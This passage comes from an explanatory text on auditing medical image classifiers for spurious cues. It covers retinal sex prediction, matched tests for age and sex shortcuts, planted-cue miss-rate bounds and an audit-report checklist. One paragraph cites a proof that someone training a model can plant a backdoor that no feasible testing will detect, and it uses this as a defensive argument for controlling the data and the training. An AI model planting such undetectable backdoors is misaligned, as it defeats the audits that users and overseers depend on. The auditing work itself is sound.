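Fresh data provides another safeguard. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, used it to study the retinal networks. They looked at attribution maps, and at pictures altered to look more male or more female to a network. From these, they listed 14 measurable ways in which men's and women's retinas might differ. They tested all 14 on 100 new photographs without any correction, and then retested nine on another 400 with a correction for nine tests. Five held up. Their preprint, *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery* (2023), gives the size of each difference in standard deviations:

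| Measurement | First 100 photographs | Next 400 photographs | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of vessel branches | 1.07 | 0.27 | Yes |
| Number of branching points | 0.98 | 0.30 | Yes |
| Total length of vessels | 0.79 | 0.21 | Yes |
| Area of the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye | 0.71 | 0.12 | No |
| Vessel coverage, upper outer quarter | 0.61 | 0.19 | Yes |
| Vessel coverage, whole retina | 0.59 | 0.01 | No |
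| Size of the vessel-free zone at the centre | 0.55 | 0.02 | No |
| Vessel coverage, lower outer quarter | 0.51 | 0.05 | No |
| Brightness of the ring around the optic disc | 0.35 | 0.24 | Yes |

Correcting the first set of results would not have been enough, because the area of the optic disc and the vessel coverage of the whole retina would still have passed with each p-value multiplied by 14, and neither held up in the fresh data. The first set came from only 75 patients and probably happened to include men with unusually rich vessels, which would have inflated several measurements together. Four of the five confirmed differences shrank to about a third of their original size or less, so an auditor should report the effect from the fresh data.

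The confirmation is a little weaker than it looks. The p-values match one-sided tests, which count only differences in the expected direction. One-sided tests are defensible here because the first set had already fixed the direction, but only three of the five would have passed two-sided tests. The tests also treated the 400 photographs as independent, although they came from 297 people.

Fresh data works only once. An auditor who revises the search after seeing the result needs another set for the next confirmation.

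### Reliance in ordinary pictures

The five confirmed differences exist in people's retinas, but this doesn't show that the network uses them. Delavari and colleagues argue that the network does use them, because its own behaviour suggested them. A better test would be to edit an image, for example by darkening only the ring around the optic disc, and see whether the score moves towards "male".

The size of the edit has to be realistic. In the 400 photographs, the ring was darker in men by an average of 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about three grey levels out of 255. A network that responds when someone darkens the ring by 50 levels may hardly respond to the differences in ordinary photographs.

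The five differences also seem too small to explain everything the network does. If they were independent and normally distributed, a classifier that used all five would have an AUC of about 0.65. The true figure is probably lower, since three of them measure much the same network of vessels. The preprint's version of the network that suggested them had an AUC of 0.73 on photographs from the same hospital. (Those patients were much older, so the comparison is rough.)

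An auditor can also test for reliance without editing pictures, by checking whether the model's score correlates with the cue among examples with the same label. Sharma did this for age in glaucoma classifiers, using only eyes without glaucoma. In PAPILA, a small dataset whose healthy patients are younger than its glaucoma patients, the correlation between age and the glaucoma score was 0.26 to 0.30. In ODIR-5K, where age and glaucoma are only weakly linked, it was 0.07 to 0.11. Unedited pictures complement edited ones because they are exactly what the model would receive in use, but age changes many things in an eye at once, so an auditor can't tell from the correlation which of them the model responds to.

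### Deciding whether the cue is spurious

A cue that comes from one clinic's equipment should stop working at a clinic with different equipment, but accuracy can also drop because the patients differ. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) trained a network on photographs from UK Biobank, a large health study. Its accuracy was 86.5% on later photographs from the same study and 78.6% on 252 photographs from Moorfields, a specialist eye hospital. Disease at the fovea, the spot of sharpest vision, probably explains most of this drop. Many of the Moorfields patients had it, and accuracy was 69.4% for them and 85.4% for the others.

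This is evidence for a real anatomical signal, though both sites used cameras from the same manufacturer and photographed people in Britain. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* distinguishes correlations created by sampling from those that exist in the world. Comparing sites can expose only the first kind.

Comparing accuracy across ages gives a different kind of evidence. Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2026), in *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, describe a series of studies that predict sex from measurements such as the angles of the vessels and the colour around the optic disc. Accuracy was 73.1% in children aged about 11.5 and 80.4% in adults over 40. It was lower in children aged 8.5, although the article gives two figures for them, 56.3% and 63.2%. An effect of sex hormones would be expected to grow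 stronger around puberty, but there is no obvious reason why a camera artefact would.

Yamashita and colleagues compare the 80.4%, which came from 42 measurements, with a network's "97% accuracy". That figure is Poplin's AUC of 0.97, which corresponds to an accuracy of roughly 91% if the scores are normally distributed. On that assumption, the unexplained gap is about 11 percentage points rather than 17.

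People can learn some of the signal. Delavari and colleagues taught the confirmed differences to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 non-experts. Both groups' accuracy rose from about 50% to about 66%, according to the Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute's *novel ai model explains retinal sex difference* (2024). The institute takes the remaining errors as a sign that more differences are undiscovered, but they could also mean that people are bad at judging small differences by eye.

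Domain experts can distinguish cues that no statistical test would separate. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023), Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues trained an image generator to exaggerate, one at a time, the properties that a classifier responds to, and showed the images to a panel of doctors, engineers and social scientists. One classifier predicted low haemoglobin from photographs of the outside of the eye. It responded to less prominent blood vessels, a known sign of the condition, and to thicker eyeliner. Low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, so the panel concluded that the classifier was probably using make-up as a stand-in for sex.

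The panel was less sure about the cues the classifier used to predict sex from retinal images. The classifier associated more visible vessels in the choroid, the layer behind the retina, with men, but earlier research had suggested the opposite. The panel suspected a peculiarity of the dataset, such as differences in short-sightedness or pigmentation. A network can use both real anatomical differences and quirks of its dataset, so an auditor needs to judge each cue separately.

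Experts can also find an explanation for almost any result. In chest X-rays, a higher collarbone lowered a network's estimated probability that the patient was Black. A panel of experts considered bedside imaging and curvature of the spine, but both should have had the opposite effect. The panel then suggested that the dataset's unusual mix of patients might be responsible. Experts' agreement is more informative if they write down the direction of the effect they expect before they see the result.

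Sometimes the cue and the disease look alike. Ageing and glaucoma both change the optic disc, so removing age from a model's features can lower its accuracy even if the model doesn't use age as a shortcut. To tell whether it does, Sharma pairs each patient who has the disease with a healthy patient of the same sex and nearly the same age, so that age and sex no longer predict the disease within these pairs. If removing age and sex still lowers accuracy more than removing random directions does, the disease probably resembles ageing in the model's features.

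In tests on all patients, removing age and sex lowered the AUC for all 12 combinations of model and disease. In PAPILA the loss was 0.032 to 0.090, and it disappeared in 79 pairs matched on age. For enlarged hearts, a loss of 0.002 to 0.008 remained after matching on age alone but disappeared after matching on both age and sex, so an auditor who matched only on age would have mistaken a shortcut based on sex for a biological signal.

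### What a clean result is worth

A search that finds nothing is informative only if it would have found something. To estimate how often it misses, the auditor can plant known cues, train a network on each altered dataset, check that the network has learned the cue and run the search. If the true miss rate is $m$, the chance of finding all of $n$ planted cues is $(1-m)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $m$ that makes this chance 5%:

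$$m = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For 60 cues out of 60, the bound is 4.9%. If the search misses three of the 60, it rises to about 12%.

The bound applies only to cues like those planted. If the 60 planted cues include ten of each of six kinds, such as stripes, tags, compression, colour shifts, noise and pairs that work only together, the bound for each kind is 26%. Cue strength also matters, so the auditor should plant each kind at several strengths and report the lowest strength at which the search reliably finds it.

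Someone other than the person running the search should choose which cues to plant. Otherwise, the searcher could adjust the settings until the known cue appears, as Delzer and Bender did. The main drawback of planting cues is the computation required, since 60 cues can mean training 60 networks.

*SHORTKIT-ML* applied the idea to 12 detection methods, using synthetic embeddings instead of pictures. Each embedding was a list of random numbers, a few of which differed between two groups of people by a set number of standard deviations. The table shows how often each method reported a cue in lists of 128 numbers:

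| Method | No cue | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering | 0% | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Probe | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Statistical tests | 40% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Geometric comparison | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Frequency-based test | – | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Three other methods, each | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Four other methods, each | – | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The framework's remedy is to require at least seven of the 12 methods to agree. This produced no false alarms, but it missed the weakest cues. Only five methods can affect the result, because three always report a cue and four never do. The rule therefore requires four of those five to report one. With longer embeddings, the geometric and frequency-based methods also began to report cues that weren't there.

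The four methods that flagged nothing may still be useful. They rely on how a model trains or what it predicts, and the synthetic embeddings included neither. Two of them detected all three known cues in the CelebA portraits. A method's score on planted cues therefore depends on whether the test includes the information that method uses.

Sharma also planted cues, to learn how small an overlap between disease and ageing the matched test could detect. The method was to shift the features of patients with the disease towards "older" by a fraction of a standard deviation:

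| Features | Planted shift | Loss of AUC, all patients | Loss beyond the control, matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | None | 0.022 | None |
| Retina | 0.25 | 0.081 | 0.004 |
| Retina | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.007 |
| Chest X-ray | None | 0.023 | None |
| Chest X-ray | 0.25 | 0.048 | 0.010 |
| Chest X-ray | 0.5 | 0.075 | 0.024 |

Most of a planted overlap disappears in the matched test because the retrained classifier can rebuild the lost signal from related features. False alarms reached 0.005, which Sharma takes as the smallest loss the test can resolve. Sharma concludes that shortcuts best explain all 12 results. This is convincing for enlarged hearts, because the test clearly detected even the smaller planted overlap in the chest X-rays. It is less convincing for the retinal photographs in ODIR-5K, where the smaller planted overlap added 0.059 to the loss on all patients but the test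 missed it. The real losses were 0.022 or less, so an overlap could account for them without the test detecting it.

### When to stop

No finite list of transformations covers every possible cue. If each picture has 20 independent yes-or-no properties, each present in half the pictures, there are 1,048,555 ways to combine two or more of them by XOR. If the label equals one of these combinations, all the others predict it no better than chance. Ruling out a million combinations would therefore give no information about which of the remaining 48,555 is the cue, if any.

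Training favours simple cues, so an accidental shortcut is unlikely to involve many properties at once. However, Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a model can deliberately plant a backdoor that no feasible amount of testing will find. Controlling the data and the training is therefore safer than searching a finished model from an untrusted supplier.

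For an ordinary model, a practical point to stop is when a network can no longer predict the label from pictures with the known cues removed and the object covered. The auditor can test this with the original network or a new one trained on these pictures. The worked example ended with an accuracy of 58%, so that search had to continue. An accuracy of 50% on 1,000 pictures would be a reasonable place to stop, although the margin of error is about 3 percentage points, so the test could miss a weak cue. It also misses any cue that works only in combination with the object, because the object is covered.

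Sometimes the auditor runs out of time or money before explaining all of the model's performance, as may have happened with models that predict sex from retinal images. The auditor can then report how much performance remains unexplained and recommend using the model only at sites where someone has tested it.

### What an audit report should state

1. **The task.** State what the model is supposed to use, who decided this, and which version of the model and its preprocessing the audit covers.
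2. **The data.** Describe its sources, how the auditor divided it, and how many times anyone looked at the final test set.
3. **Everything tried.** List all the named cues and transformations, including those that led nowhere, and the correction for their number.
4. **The controls.** Give the effect of an empty round trip and the range of effects from edits of equal size.
5. **Each finding.** Report separately how decodable the cue is, how much the model relies on it in realistic pictures, and why the auditor considers it spurious or legitimate. Include effect sizes from fresh data, and name any expert judgement that rests on one person.
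6. **The planted cues.** Give the kinds and strengths, how many the search found, and how often it raised a false alarm.
7. **What remains.** State how well the label can still be predicted after removing everything found, with a margin of error.
8. **When to repeat the audit.** New equipment, new preprocessing and further training can each change which cues the model uses.

Overall accuracy may not show that the last of these has happened. When Sharma trained one of the retinal models further on PAPILA, the model's AUC for glaucoma stayed at about 0.83, but the correlation between its score and age in healthy eyes rose from 0.26 to between 0.47 and 0.50.
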